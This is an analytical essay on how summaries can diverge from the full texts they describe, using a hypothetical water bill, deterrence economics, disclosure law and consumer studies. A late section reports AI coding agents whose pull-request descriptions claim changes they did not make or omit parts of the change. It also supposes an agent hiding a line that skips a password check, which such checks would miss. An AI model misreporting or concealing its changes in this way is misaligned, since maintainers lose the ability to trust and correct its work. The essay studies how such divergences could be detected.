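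Australia has tried something close to severance alone, in its law on unfair terms in standard contracts. Not-for-profit Law's *Unfair contract terms* (2025) explains that a void term drops out of the contract and the business cannot enforce it. In 2022 Andrew Leigh, the minister presenting a bill to add penalties, said that this remedy "has not provided sufficient deterrence", according to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin. The penalties apply to contracts made, renewed or varied since 9 November 2023. Leigh was arguing for his own bill, and an unfair term need not be hidden. Still, his complaint is what we would expect from the model, because a business that loses only the unfair term is no worse off than if it had left the term out.

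### How large a penalty has to be

The formula for the liability rule comes from the economics of crime. In *Crime and Punishment* (Becker, 1974), Becker assumed that people commit an offence if they expect more from it than from any other use of their time and resources. Someone who would gain Y from an offence and face a penalty f with probability p has an expected utility of pU(Y − f) + (1 − p)U(Y), where U is the utility of money. If the person is indifferent to risk, this simplifies to Y − pf, which is the model's G − pL. In Becker's formula, an offender who is caught pays the penalty but keeps the proceeds, just as the water company keeps clause 212 under a liability rule.

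The penalty therefore has to exceed G/p to deter the company. In the example, G/p is $25 million, so a $20 million penalty is too small even though it is twice what the company stands to gain.

Ordinary damages will often be smaller still, because courts base them on the victims' losses. If the households lose $10 million, the same amount the company gains, and all of them recover their full losses when the clause is found, the company still expects to gain $6 million, because it pays only if somebody finds the clause. If each household must also prove that it relied on the summary, few will recover anything.

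The Australian penalties address this by taking the gain into account. *Are your standard contract terms unfair*, by Sierra Legal, another law firm, explains that the maximum for a company is the greatest of several amounts, including A$50 million and three times the benefit it obtained. If a court imposed three times the benefit, concealment would lose money on average whenever p was above one third. The water company's expected gain would be 10 − 0.4 × 30 = −2. A fixed maximum deters much less when the gain is large. Gilbert + Tobin report that the Australian government worried large businesses might treat breaches as an "acceptable cost of doing business", because the base maximum had stayed at A$10 million for nearly 30 years.

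A legislature can also combine the override with the $20 million penalty. Neither deters the water company by itself, but together they do. Under both, it expects to keep $7 million from the clause and pay $8 million in penalties, which leaves it $1 million worse off than if it had disclosed. With the override in place, any penalty above $17.5 million deters it.

Becker also considered whether harsher penalties could make up for weaker detection. A 40 per cent chance of paying $25 million and a 10 per cent chance of paying $100 million both cost $10 million on average. Since detection is expensive, the cheapest way to deter people who are indifferent to risk would be to check very rarely and impose enormous penalties. But people who enjoy risk respond more to the chance of being caught than to the size of the penalty. Becker cited estimates for seven serious crimes in the United States, in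 which that chance usually had the larger effect.

Those estimates cover crimes such as robbery and burglary, and drafters may behave differently. More fundamentally, enormous penalties deter only a drafter that can pay them, and an AI system has no money of its own.

### What full nullity puts at stake

Full nullity deters the company in the first case because it would risk $30 million of repair work to gain $10 million from the clause. With the same p and t, nullity deters only if the rest of the bill is worth more than about $23.3 million to the company. If the rest is worth only $5 million (V = 5), the company has so little to lose that concealment is worth $5.5 million.

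Timing matters just as much. With $30 million at stake in the repairs, nullity no longer deters the company if it can take more than 37.5 per cent of the value before anyone finds the clause. If it can take 90 per cent, nullity would deter it only if the repairs were worth more than $240 million.

A drafter has some control over both numbers. The company could put its pricing clause in a bill on another subject that it doesn't care about, unless a single-subject rule prevented this. It could also write the clause to pay out early, for instance by having the city sell it the reservoirs in the first month. A rule that takes effect only after discovery is weak against provisions that act at once.

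Only the value of the repairs to the company helps to deter it. If the bill were voided, the council and the households would also lose the pipes, which they may need far more than the company needs the work. This could discourage councillors who found clause 212 from challenging it, or make a court reluctant to void the bill. The company would then have less to fear from discovery, which has the same effect in the model as a lower p.

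### Whether silence would give the drafter away

So far the councillors have believed the summary. In 1981 two economists showed that if a drafter cannot lie, suspicious readers can force the drafter to disclose everything, even without any of these rules.

Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981) describes a seller with a closed box that can hold up to 100 apples. The seller may say nothing about the number, but may not state a false one. A buyer who sees no label should assume the box is empty, because a seller with three apples would have written "at least three". For the same reason, the buyer should read "at least six" as exactly six. Since buyers assume the lowest number the label allows, the seller might as well state the true number. Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) proved a similar result for a salesman who can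 withhold facts about a product but cannot misreport them.

Several of the assumptions behind this reasoning fail for the water bill. If they held, councillors would treat a summary that did not mention who sets prices as a warning that the bill changed who sets them, and the company would gain nothing by leaving the change out.

Grossman's buyers know that the number of apples matters and that the seller has counted them, but the councillors considering a bill on pipes have no particular reason to ask about prices. Grossman recognised this difficulty in a footnote on houses, which can have so many defects that a buyer doesn't know what to ask about.

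Milgrom pointed out that his result holds only if the buyer can verify the statement "I have reported everything I know." A councillor could verify the same statement from a drafter only by reading the whole bill.

Milgrom also considered a buyer who can absorb only k of N facts, which is much closer to the position of someone reading a summary. The seller reports the k most favourable facts. The buyer can infer that the others are no better than the worst one reported, but not tell how bad they are. If the water bill's summary has room for five provisions, the company will choose the five most popular. The summary of an otherwise identical bill without clause 212 would contain the same five, so a reader can't tell from the summary whether the bill contains clause 212.

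A vote can also prevent full disclosure, even if nobody can lie and there is plenty of space. Grossman's seller gets a higher price for every extra apple, but a drafter only needs a yes. Titova and Zhang (2025), in *Persuasion with Verifiable Information*, show that full disclosure need not follow when the person deciding has only a few options, such as buying or not buying. Suppose four bills in five are harmless and worth 10 to the council, while the fifth contains a hidden clause and is worth −20. The average bill is worth 4, so the council approves bills whose summaries don't show whether they contain such a clause. The drafter of a harmless bill therefore has no need to prove anything, and the drafter of a harmful one can win approval by staying silent too. If more than a third of bills had hidden clauses, the council would reject bills with such summaries, and drafters of harmless bills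 would have a reason to offer proof.

The council could also get drafters to disclose by assuming the worst whenever a summary left a question open, but people do not reliably do this. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports laboratory experiments in which participants with private information disclosed it when it was favourable and withheld it when it was not. Many of the people they were trying to influence were not suspicious enough of silence unless they received repeated feedback, which a voter deciding on one ballot measure does not get.

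A rule with a penalty might restore some of the pressure to disclose. Grossman also showed that where a seller cannot easily prove a product's quality, a full warranty can take the place of proof, and buyers should distrust a seller who offers less. The council could ask every drafter to warrant that its summary is complete. An honest drafter can sign with little to fear, so a refusal would look suspicious. But the water company would sign too if the penalty were $20 million, because it would still expect to gain $2 million. A refusal is informative only if the penalty is large enough to make a dishonest drafter refuse. The council would learn even less from a promise that the summary will override the text, because the company could make that promise while hiding the clause and end up no worse off than if it had disclosed it.

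### Mistakes, reputation and checking

In the model, every divergence is deliberate. If the company instead accidentally leaves out a clause that is worth nothing to it, an override costs it nothing. Its expected loss is 0.3 × $30 million = $9 million under full nullity, and $8 million under a liability rule that ignores intent. Full nullity, the only one of the three rules that deters concealment in the first case, is also the harshest on an honest mistake.

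This can be useful because it gives the company a reason to check for mistakes. If there were a one in ten chance of such a mistake, a check that was certain to catch it would be worth up to $900,000 under full nullity and up to $800,000 under liability. Under an override rule, the company would have no financial reason to check. But drafters can also protect themselves by putting everything in the summary. Grossman argued that broad legal duties to disclose led companies issuing shares to disclose so much, to avoid lawsuits, that investors could no longer tell good companies from bad ones. He urged "extreme caution" about extending his argument against such duties to cases where disclosure is costly, as it is when a summary has to be short.

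The model also covers only one bill, so the company has no reputation to protect. *Product Quality with Information Dissemination and Switching Costs* (Rasmusen 1989) builds on a 1981 model by Benjamin Klein and Keith Leffler, in which sellers keep quality high because they expect to profit from future sales. A law firm that drafts for the council every year has a similar reason to be honest, unlike a company that needs only one bill. If the firm would lose $30 million of future work when somebody found a hidden clause, its expected loss would be $12 million. That would deter it from hiding a clause worth $10 million, even without a lawsuit.

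The chance of discovery, p, is not fixed either. In *Persuasion under the Threat of Verification* (2025), a sender decides how much costly information to give people who can also investigate for themselves. Making investigation easier can lead the sender to provide less information, and in some cases the sender benefits. People also have less reason to investigate if they expect to learn from someone else's findings. A councillor who assumes that a colleague or a computer program has compared the summary with the bill may not open the bill. Easier checking could therefore raise p by less than hoped, and a drafter deciding whether to hide a clause will consider how often people actually check.

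## Omissions, vague wording and length limits: deciding what counts as a divergence

A summary can be checked against its full text for soundness and completeness. It is sound if every statement in it is true of the text, and complete if it has no material omissions, meaning that it covers every provision that could change the ratifier's decision.

Suppose the water bill's summary is one sentence, "This bill pays for repairs to the city's water pipes." The bill does pay for repairs, so the summary is sound, but a councillor who reads it will not learn about clause 212 and its automated pricing. A rule that tests only for soundness lets the drafter hide any provision by leaving it out.

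The drafter might instead write, "This bill deals with repairs to the city's water pipes and related pricing matters." This is also sound, and the drafter can argue that it is complete, because clause 212 is a pricing matter. But the same words would fit a bill that froze prices for ten years, or one that only changed households' payment date. A better test of completeness is whether the summary lets a reader tell the provision from a harmless one on the same subject.

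### How drafters respond to each standard

A drafter who is liable only for false statements has good reason to avoid definite ones. Instead of "The council will continue to approve all prices", which is false if the bill contains clause 212, the drafter can write "prices may change", which can hardly ever be false.

In US securities law, Rule 10b-5(b) forbids false statements and also half-truths, which are true as far as they go but leave out a critical qualification. In *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L.P.* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court held unanimously that investors cannot sue under this rule over a pure omission, where the company says nothing, even if another regulation required it to disclose the fact. They must identify a statement that the omission made misleading. Macquarie's subsidiary stored a fuel oil that typically contains close to 3 per cent sulphur. In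 2016 the UN's shipping agency adopted a cap of 0.5 per cent on sulphur in ship fuel, to apply by 2020, and Macquarie did not discuss the cap in its public offering documents. In 2018 it announced that customers had contracted for less storage, partly because the market for this oil had declined, and its share price fell 41 per cent.

Under such a rule, the water company would be safer leaving prices out of the summary than writing "and related pricing matters", because an objector can call a summary that mentions prices a half-truth. The objector could still attack a summary that covers only pipes. The Court defined a pure omission as silence in circumstances that give it no special significance, but people read a summary to find out what matters in a document, so what it leaves out arguably does have significance. The Court did not have to consider that argument.

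Vague wording may also make little difference to how readers interpret a drafter's text. University of Chicago Law School's *Bringing Data to the Privacy Debate* describes an experiment in which Lior Strahilevitz and Matthew Kugler showed 1,441 Americans excerpts from privacy policies on Google's scanning of emails and Facebook's use of facial recognition. Some read older, vague wording and others read newer, explicit wording. The two groups interpreted the policies alike, and many people in both believed they had agreed to practices they found highly intrusive. Strahilevitz thought that lay readers rely on their experience and beliefs more than on a policy's language. Councillors have no experience of automated water pricing, so explicit wording might make more difference to them.

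A drafter who is liable for omissions will tend to include everything. In *TSC Industries, Inc. v. Northway, Inc.* (1976), a shareholder complained that a proxy statement, the document shareholders receive before a vote, omitted facts about how far National Industries already controlled TSC. National had bought 34 per cent of TSC and was asking TSC's shareholders to approve the sale of all its assets to National. The appeals court had treated a fact as material if a reasonable shareholder "might" consider it important. The U.S. Supreme Court thought this threshold too low, because managers who feared liability might "bury the shareholders in an avalanche of trivial information". Justice Breyer had a similar worry about binding pension summaries in the CIGNA case.

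The Court replaced "might" with a stricter test. An omission is material only if there is a "substantial likelihood" that the missing fact would matter to a reasonable shareholder deciding how to vote. The shareholder does not have to prove that the fact would have changed anyone's vote. Under this test, omitting clause 212 would clearly be material, since a councillor deciding on the bill would want to know about a transfer of power over prices. Omitting a clause that raises the late payment fee from $10 to $15 probably would not be material, although some councillor might care. The drafter can therefore leave out the late fee, which makes clause 212 easier to find in a summary that includes it.

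All these drafters and readers were human. An AI drafter that could try hundreds of wordings would presumably find vague ones that pass a test of soundness, and it could just as easily overwhelm readers with detail.

### What a length limit does

A length limit stops drafters from overloading a summary with detail, but it makes some omissions unavoidable. If a plain description of one provision takes 15 words, the water bill's 150-word summary has room for ten. If 14 provisions would each matter to a reasonable councillor, even an honest drafter must leave out four or squeeze several into a phrase such as "related matters". A nullity rule that applied to every material omission would therefore void the bill whatever the drafter did.

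The Supreme Court's test cannot solve this, because it only separates material provisions from immaterial ones. All 14 are material, so someone has to rank them. A dishonest drafter can also manipulate the ranking by adding provisions. If clause 212 is the eighth most important provision in the bill, the company can push it out of the top ten by adding three that matter more to councillors, perhaps generous discounts. A limit that grew with the number of material provisions would prevent this, but the summary would be longer.

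The drafter is the worst person to do the ranking. A regulator can list the required contents in advance, as the EU has done for investment products, but may not foresee a clause like 212. A court can judge the particular bill, but only after the drafter has had to decide what to include. One could also ask readers which provisions would surprise them.

### Asking readers what they expect

Yale law professors Ayres and Schwartz developed this idea for consumer contracts in *The No-Reading Problem in Consumer Contract Law* (2014). They start from the fact that customers know a good deal about contracts they have not read. New car buyers, for example, know that the warranty will run out. The problem arises when customers expect a better term than the contract contains, which Ayres and Schwartz call term optimism.

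In a 1989 survey of 1,484 American adults about home insurance, slightly more than half wrongly thought that a standard policy excluded riot damage. Insurers have a reason to correct that mistake themselves, because it reduces their sales. But most of those who gave an opinion on flood damage wrongly thought that the policy covered it, and insurers have no reason to correct that mistake because they gain from it.

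Under the proposal, a seller with more than 500 employees or over $20 million in annual retail sales would have to survey its customers about its terms. If significantly more than half expected something better than a term provides, that term would normally bind customers only if the seller showed it in a warning box with a standard government border and the customer agreed separately to the contents of the box. Terms that customers already expected would bind them even if they appeared only in the small print.

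Under Ayres and Schwartz's proposal, a seller could not enforce an unexpected term without a warning, so it would not benefit from leaving the term out. To discourage vague wording, the proposal would require the seller to show by independent testing that most people who read the warning understood what the term does. To limit the number of warnings, it would bar expected terms from the warning box and require the seller to list the others in order of their importance to customers. The seller could skip a warning if most customers who understood the term would rather not have received one. Rivals, consumer groups and academics could submit their own surveys if they thought the seller had asked its questions in a way that hid the problem.

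The main sanction is that the seller loses the undisclosed term, which amounts to severance. The law professor Wilkinson-Ryan points out in *The Psychology of Misleadingness* (2025) that a firm that risks only that loss can expect to profit from including such a term, as the water company could. Ayres and Schwartz would also let customers sue under state laws against deceptive trade practices, which could make including the term more costly for the firm.

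### The Facebook study

Ayres and Schwartz showed how a seller might carry out such a survey by having a student question 242 people about Facebook's terms. Between November 2012 and January 2013, he set up a table at three places on the Yale campus and one at a nearby grocery store, and paid each person $5 to answer 25 questions. About 77 per cent said they had never read the terms. One question described a grandmother seeing an advertisement for a pizza chain with her grandchild's name and photograph, because the grandchild had "liked" the chain's page. Fifty-four per cent correctly answered that Facebook could do this.

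A random half of the participants could answer "I have no idea", while the rest had to give their best guess. Judging by the guesses of the second group, 21 of the 25 terms needed no warning. Most of that group were too optimistic about the other four, which included what outsiders could do with a "public" post. In places the article gives the number needing a warning as five, apparently because most people were also wrong about which state's law applied, though it was unclear whether the true answer was worse for them.

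So a contract that almost nobody reads might need only four or five warnings, which would fit into a very short summary. But if "I have no idea" counts as a reason to warn, the number rises from five to eleven. Ayres and Schwartz preferred to make people guess, because they calculated that 41 per cent of the "no idea" answers would have been correct guesses, which is better than chance. That is a weak reason to treat those people as informed, because someone who correctly guesses that a website may use their photograph did not necessarily expect it to.

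The sample was also small and unusual (29 per cent had had some legal education), and Ayres and Schwartz offered the results only as an illustration. A real survey would have to detect a departure of five percentage points from an even split four times out of five, which by the usual formula takes nearly 800 people. Even then, a term that 45 per cent of customers misunderstood would need no warning.

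### Whether a warning changes the decision

Ayres and Schwartz argue that people who ignore contracts might still read the box. They say people skip contracts because reading them takes more effort than it is worth, and a few standard warnings take much less effort. They did not test whether the box improved understanding.

Public Citizen's *Joshua Mitts Experiment on Mandatory Disclosure* describes a lawyer's test of how warnings about contract terms affect consumers' choices. One group of participants first identified unfavourable terms that they would not expect in two kinds of consumer contract. A second group then chose between two very similar providers with identical contracts, one of which had to display warnings about those terms. Three warnings had almost no effect on people's choices. With six, 20 to 30 per cent fewer people chose the provider that gave the warnings, and bigger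 discounts did little to win them back. Understanding rose by 9 to 10 per cent in both cases.

People who avoided the provider with six warnings often ended up with the same terms from its rival, which gave no warnings. They may have reacted more to the length of the list than to its contents. If so, an honest drafter who discloses six unwelcome provisions could lose customers to a dishonest one who discloses none, unless the rule binds both. The proposal partly addresses this by requiring small sellers to repeat the warnings of larger competitors with similar terms.

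Other experiments are more discouraging. Ben-Shahar and Chilton (2016), in *Simplification of Privacy Disclosures*, ran a survey on risky sexual behaviour and varied the privacy notice that people saw first. Plainer wording and clearer layout had little or no effect on what people understood or were willing to reveal. The clearest version stated that the researchers would sell participants' data and give it to insurers. Chilton told the University of Chicago Law School that the people shown this version were very pleased with the policy, as was a control group that saw a blank screen. Wilkinson-Ryan (2017), in *The Perverse Consequences of Disclosing Standard Terms*, found that disclosing harsh terms early did not change people's choices, but made them assume later that the terms were enforceable. A warning box could therefore discourage complaints without improving decisions.

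*Improving consumer comprehension* (2019), the Behavioural Insights Team's review for the UK government, is more optimistic. It lists standardised summary tables among the techniques that could help people understand contracts, but only as ideas to test. The failures above mostly concern people with little at stake, whereas a councillor has a duty to think about the bill and colleagues who may ask questions, so a warning might have more effect in a council than on a website.

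The council could not survey past customers about a new bill, but it could show the summary to people who had not seen the text and ask them, "Who will set water prices if this bill passes?" If most of them answered "the council", the summary would have failed, whether through omission or vague wording. The question has to be specific, because anyone who had read "related pricing matters" would correctly answer "Does the bill affect prices?" Somebody who knows about clause 212 therefore has to write the question, and if the drafter will not, opponents need enough time with the full text to do it.

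### What ordinary people find misleading

The American Law Institute is a body of lawyers and judges that publishes influential restatements of US law. Under section 7 of its 2024 Restatement of Consumer Contracts, a business acts deceptively if its conduct has the effect of "obscuring the presentation of a material term of the contract or of its effect". This would plausibly cover both the vague phrase "related pricing matters" and a summary overloaded with trivia, but a court still has to decide what obscures a term for ordinary people.

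Wilkinson-Ryan put a version of that question to 1,501 American adults in a preregistered survey. Each participant read about one advertisement, in which a note in smaller print qualified an attractive claim. A home supply store offered a refrigerator for $499, but the total cost was $623. A car insurer promised to "cover everything", but did not cover broken glass. A bank offered an account with no fee, but charged $9 a month if the balance was below $500. Half the participants were given a specific note, such as "Windshield and glass damage not covered", and the rest a vague one, such as "Terms and conditions apply". The table shows the percentage who agreed with each statement, first for the specific note and then for the vague one.

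| Statement | Refrigerator | Insurance | Bank account |
|---|---|---|---|
| The advertisement is misleading | 91 / 89 | 50 / 69 | 77 / 85 |
| The customer is to blame | 49 / 46 | 70 / 56 | 59 / 61 |
| The customer should be able to cancel or get the deposit back | 58 / 62 | 26 / 34 | 24 / 25 |
| The law should prohibit such advertising | 84 / 88 | 56 / 70 | 73 / 79 |
| The customer agreed to the transaction | 52 / 39 | 87 / 80 | 79 / 79 |

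The specific note clearly changed how misleading people found the insurance advertisement, but not the refrigerator advertisement. Nine in ten people thought it misleading to advertise a low price in large print even when the true price appeared below. People would therefore probably still find a summary misleading if its drafter made a false promise about price at the top and corrected it at the bottom.

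Participants also learned what had happened to the customer before they judged the advertisement. Evasive wording is easier to spot once you know what it concealed, which may explain why they objected to vague wording about insurance, while participants in Strahilevitz and Kugler's experiment treated vague and explicit privacy policies alike. The councillors might not question "related pricing matters" before the vote, even if they would probably find it outrageous after their first automated price rise.

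Most people wanted the law to prohibit the advertisements, but far fewer would have released the customer from the agreement. With the vague note, 79 per cent would have banned the bank's advertisement and only 25 per cent would have let the customer cancel without the fee. More than half of all participants thought the advertisement was misleading and also blamed the customer. This suggests that the public might accept strict rules about what a summary must contain more readily than a rule that undoes the agreement afterwards. The comparison with legislation is loose, because a household that pays more under clause 212 never agreed to the bill and is harder to blame for not reading it.

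### Effects that no single clause reveals

Some effects come from several provisions together, as with one of the four Facebook terms that needed a warning. Users could set their list of friends to "Only Me", but if a friend's own list was public, anyone could see the connection on it. Accurately describing each setting would not have warned users of this. Facebook's main terms also incorporated policies on separate pages, including many of its most important privacy rules, which a summary of the main document alone would have missed. In Massachusetts, the proposed tax cut applied to capital gains only because existing law tied one rate to another.

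Suppose clause 40 of the water bill defines "operating costs" to include fees that the water company pays to its own subsidiaries, and clause 118 automatically adds any rise in operating costs to household bills. Neither clause looks alarming on its own, but together they let the company pay a subsidiary an extra $6 million and recover it by charging each of the city's 100,000 households $60. A summary could describe both clauses accurately and still leave the council unaware of this. A complete summary therefore has to describe the clauses' combined effects as well as each clause.

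The Supreme Court's test of materiality can take account of how facts combine. Bracewell's *Materiality in Review* (2024) quotes the 1976 ruling, which requires that the omitted fact would have "significantly altered the 'total mix' of information" available to the investor. That helped the companies in the TSC case, because the proxy statement already disclosed National's 34 per cent stake and its nominees on the board, so further evidence of control might have added little. For the water bill, the same reasoning would help an objector, because clause 40 may be trivial by itself but matters a great deal to someone who knows about clause 118. The drafter should not be able to dismiss each clause separately.

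No drafter could report on every combination of clauses, though. A bill with 300 clauses has 44,850 pairs and nearly 4.5 million groups of three. A duty to disclose only the combinations the drafter knew about would be more manageable, but an objector would then have to prove what the drafter knew.

The council could instead require every summary to answer a few fixed questions about outcomes, such as who can raise prices, whether they need anyone's approval, and the most that an average household could pay next year. To answer them, the drafter has to work out what the clauses do together, including any that depend on other laws or documents. A bill on policing would need different questions, and any set would miss outcomes that nobody thought to ask about. But some omissions would become misstatements, which are much easier to prove. Here, the correct answer to the last question is that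 there is no limit, because the company decides what its subsidiary charges. If the drafter writes "$600" instead, anyone can compare that figure with clauses 40 and 118, and an override rule would hold the company to it.

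## Who finds the divergence: complaints and automated comparison

A liability, override or nullity rule has no effect until somebody notices that the summary conflicts with the full text, and objects. The model of the water company's choice assumed a 40 per cent chance, p, that this would happen. People who lose money are the most likely to notice, since a household whose water bill jumps has a reason to find out why. But experiments with American consumers suggest that many people who discover a provision that conflicts with the summary would not object to it.

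### Why people who were misled don't complain

*Consumer Psychology and the Problem of Fine Print Fraud* (Furth-Matzkin and Sommers, 2019) reports four studies about customers who trust a seller's promise and later find that it is contradicted by a contract they signed without reading. The promise is like a drafter's summary of the contract's full text.

The first study compared 57 lay people recruited online with 57 students and graduates of Harvard and Yale law schools. They read about William, who buys a car on a payment plan that the salesperson and a flyer describe as free of fees. The contract charges him $2.99 for every payment, which adds up to several hundred dollars over five years. Among the lay people, 84 per cent thought a court would make him pay, compared with 51 per cent of the legally trained group. The lay people were also more likely to think he had consented to the fees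 (62 per cent, compared with 38 per cent). Only 32 per cent of the lay people and 21 per cent of the legally trained group thought it fair to make him pay, so most of the lay people expected a court to reach a result they did not think fair.

In the second study, 100 lay people said what they would do in the place of Jennifer, whose situation is much the same. When her contract disclosed the fee, 73 per cent would just have paid and 10 per cent mentioned legal action. Among participants who read a version that did not mention the fee, 15 per cent would have paid and 57 per cent mentioned legal action. Furth-Matzkin and Sommers also argue that fine print stops people from warning others, but the evidence for that is weaker, because few people planned to damage the company's reputation in either version (10 and 13 per cent).

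The third study had 151 participants and used three stories, about a car loan, a mortgage and a phone plan advertised as unlimited but capped at 1,000 minutes a month. It added a version in which the contract contained the unwelcome term but the seller had made no promise about it, which resembles a material omission. The table shows the percentage of participants who would have taken some action.

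| Story | False promise, contract silent | False promise, contract contradicts it | No promise, term in contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car loan | 65 | 38 | 35 |
| Phone plan | 69 | 52 | 25 |
| Mortgage | 63 | 26 | 23 |

The seller's lie made people clearly more inclined to act only in the phone plan story. In the loan and mortgage stories, they were about as passive after a lie as after silence. Customers who had been promised nothing were the least inclined to act in all three stories, which gives a drafter another reason to leave something out rather than misstate it.

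Lay people are sometimes right to be pessimistic. The mortgage story is based on a 2005 case in which a federal appeals court ruled against the borrowers because they could have read the documents. But William's story is also based on a real company, which agreed in 2015 to refund $1.5 million and waive another $1 million in fees after the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, took action against it.

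In the fourth study, some of roughly 300 participants learned that in William's state a deceived customer may be able to get out of a contract, whatever its terms. This raised the share who would act from 38 to 68 per cent, and the share who mentioned legal action from 15 to 52 per cent. The higher figures are close to those for a contract that did not mention the fees. But the informed participants still thought William had consented more, and had a weaker case, than if the contract had been silent. Furth-Matzkin and Sommers warn that the effect may be smaller in real life, where few people hear about the law just as they need it. Omri Ben-Shahar, who reviewed the article for Jotwell, an online law journal, called disclosure of this kind "useless".

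These were survey answers, and some people who say they would sue never do. Even so, the answers suggest that an override rule would be weaker for consumer contracts than the model implies. Suppose a company overcharges 1,000 customers by $350 each, and each is entitled to refuse because the summary prevails. If 73 per cent pay anyway, the company keeps $255,500 of the $350,000. *Deterring Unenforceable Terms*, an article in the Virginia Law Review, similarly argues that drafters benefit from void terms in general because people believe the terms bind them.

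A bill is different, because a single household that successfully challenged clause 212 would remove it for everyone. But in the example of the company and its subsidiary, each household lost $60, which would not pay for a lawyer's letter.

People in these studies seem to defer to whichever document they think is binding. That might help them if the summary began by stating that it prevails over the full text. Furth-Matzkin and Sommers did not test this, but the results of the fourth study make it plausible.

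They recommend that public agencies do most of the enforcement. Agencies can act for thousands of people with small losses, but they often learn of a deception from complaints, and the fine print discourages those too. Vertrue, a marketing company, sold "risk-free" memberships by telephone and disclosed the charges in fine print for more than two decades before it was ordered to repay nearly $30 million to over 500,000 people. Class actions can also combine small claims, but many sellers use the same fine print to make customers waive the right to join one.

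### How AI agents describe their own work

If the people affected are unlikely to object, somebody else has to compare the summary with the text. Software projects provide a large record of how often AI systems misdescribe their own work. When an AI coding agent finishes a change to a program, it submits a pull request containing the changed code and a description of it. The program's maintainers read the description and decide whether to accept the change. The agent here is both drafter and summariser, and the maintainers are the ratifiers.

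In *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026) examined 23,247 pull requests from five agents and scored each description from 0 to 1 for consistency with the code. Forty per cent of the score depended on whether the kinds of file the description mentioned, such as tests, had changed. Whether its length suited the amount of code and whether its wording suited the type of task counted for 30 per cent each. They classed the 406 descriptions (1.7 per cent) that scored below 0.61 as highly inconsistent.

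Two of the researchers checked 600 requests by hand to see how well the score worked. About 74 per cent of the descriptions it flagged were clearly inconsistent, but it flagged only 55 per cent of all the clearly inconsistent descriptions. If the same rates held for the whole collection, about 550 descriptions, or 2.4 per cent, would be clearly inconsistent. This is a rough estimate, because they chose the 600 to cover the range of scores rather than at random.

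They then checked 374 more of the flagged requests by hand. Of the 974 checked in total, 432 had descriptions that were at least partly wrong. Among these, 45.4 per cent claimed changes that the agent had not made, 22.0 per cent left out significant parts of the change, and 18.8 per cent were unfinished or generic text.

Maintainers accepted 115 of the 406 highly inconsistent requests (28 per cent) and 80 per cent of the others. The highly inconsistent requests they accepted took 56 hours on average, against 16 for the others they accepted. The lower acceptance rate may not mean that maintainers notice bad descriptions, because much of the gap comes from one agent. GitHub Copilot produced 234 of the 406, and maintainers accepted only 3.4 per cent of those. For another agent, Cursor, they accepted 68 per cent of the highly inconsistent requests and 73 per cent of the others, a difference that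 could be chance. Maintainers may also have rejected many requests simply because the promised work was missing.

The study measures error rather than intent, and nothing in it suggests that an agent was trying to hide anything. It also could not have detected most such attempts. Suppose an agent accurately describes 2,000 lines of changes to a payment page but adds one undisclosed line that skips the password check. The description has the right length, mentions the right files and suits the task, so it gets a good score. Gong and colleagues acknowledge that their score may miss subtle mismatches. The 1.7 per cent figure is therefore very weak evidence of how often agents make undisclosed changes. False claims may outnumber omissions in the sample partly because false claims are easier to spot.

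*How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) reports a more favourable result for the agents. Their descriptions matched the code about as well as human programmers' descriptions did, scoring 0.94 against 0.93 on one measure of similarity in meaning. But one undisclosed line would barely change that score either.

### How automated comparison works

A program that compares a summary with its full text usually begins by splitting both into claims that each make a single point. "This bill pays for repairs to the city's water pipes" is one claim. Clause 212 contains at least two: that an automated system sets water prices, and that the system does not need the council's approval.

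The program then tests the summary for soundness by searching the full text for passages that support or contradict each of the summary's claims. It also tests for completeness by checking whether each claim in the full text appears in the summary.

The second test is harder because a 150-word summary omits almost every claim in a 300-page bill, and the program has to identify which omissions matter. *OmitEHR* (2026) describes a system that checks summaries of hospital records by giving each sentence in the record two scores. One estimates how likely a clinician would be to include the sentence's content in a summary, and the other indicates whether the summary covers it. The system selects a fixed number of the most important sentences and reports any that the summary leaves out.

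A council could do the same with a bill, but a program that had learned what matters from earlier bills might give clause 212 a low score, since none of those bills gave an automated system control over prices. A drafter could also push the clause down the list by adding more important provisions to the bill, as with a length limit.

*COVERAGE-TRACE* (2026) tests whether a summary omits a fact by changing that fact in the source. For the water bill, it would replace "an automated system sets prices" with a clause such as "the council sets prices", and have a language model calculate how probable the summary is given each version. A summary that discloses the clause should be much more probable given the original. If it is equally probable given both, a reader cannot learn from it who sets prices. The phrase "related pricing matters" would probably fail this test, because it suits either version.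 The method covers only the facts that somebody chooses to test. In a trial with 80 matched pairs of covered and omitted facts, its scores separated the two with an accuracy of 0.76 to 0.83, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

The checker also needs the right documents. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) describes an AI judge that flagged a faulty answer only after it was shown three passages from the source. A council should therefore give its checker the whole bill and any laws or documents the bill refers to, not an extract chosen by the drafter.

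### How accurate it is

Even when no one has a motive to hide anything, AI systems leave a lot out of long summaries. In *GAVEL*, Dou, Mamut and Xu (2026) had 12 models summarise 100 civil rights cases, some with records as long as several novels. They compared the results with legal experts' summaries, using a checklist of 26 items such as the parties and the terms of any settlement. About 67 per cent of the details in summaries by the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, matched the experts', but its summaries contained only 55 per cent of the details the experts had included, even though the models had the checklist in advance.

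The models did worst on items such as settlements, which appear in few cases and usually near the end of the record. Clause 212 is also unusual and deep inside a long document, so a carelessly produced AI summary could easily omit it. If accidental omissions are this common, a deliberate one will not stand out from them.

These models date from 2025. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) tested newer ones, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on five document collections, including one of EU legal acts. Readers still rated human summaries higher for informativeness and faithfulness, by 0.17 to 0.51 points on a five-point scale. But they found those two models' summaries more coherent than the human ones, which may make omissions in AI summaries hard to notice. More recent models may have narrowed the difference.

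Programs are fairly good at recognising a contradiction once they have both conflicting passages. *Policy Central* (Baker, Kuo and Pollas, 2026) describes a system that looks for conflicts among the written policies of a US police department, which run to nearly 20,000 sections. In one conflict, a rule required two hours of refresher training a year and another required four. When the researchers gave the system the relevant sections, it recognised 23 of 26 conflicts. When it had to find the sections itself, it caught 16. Conflicts between rules that share no wording are especially hard to find by searching for similar text. For example, one rule barred narcotics officers from ever wearing uniform off duty, while another required uniform on extra-duty jobs.

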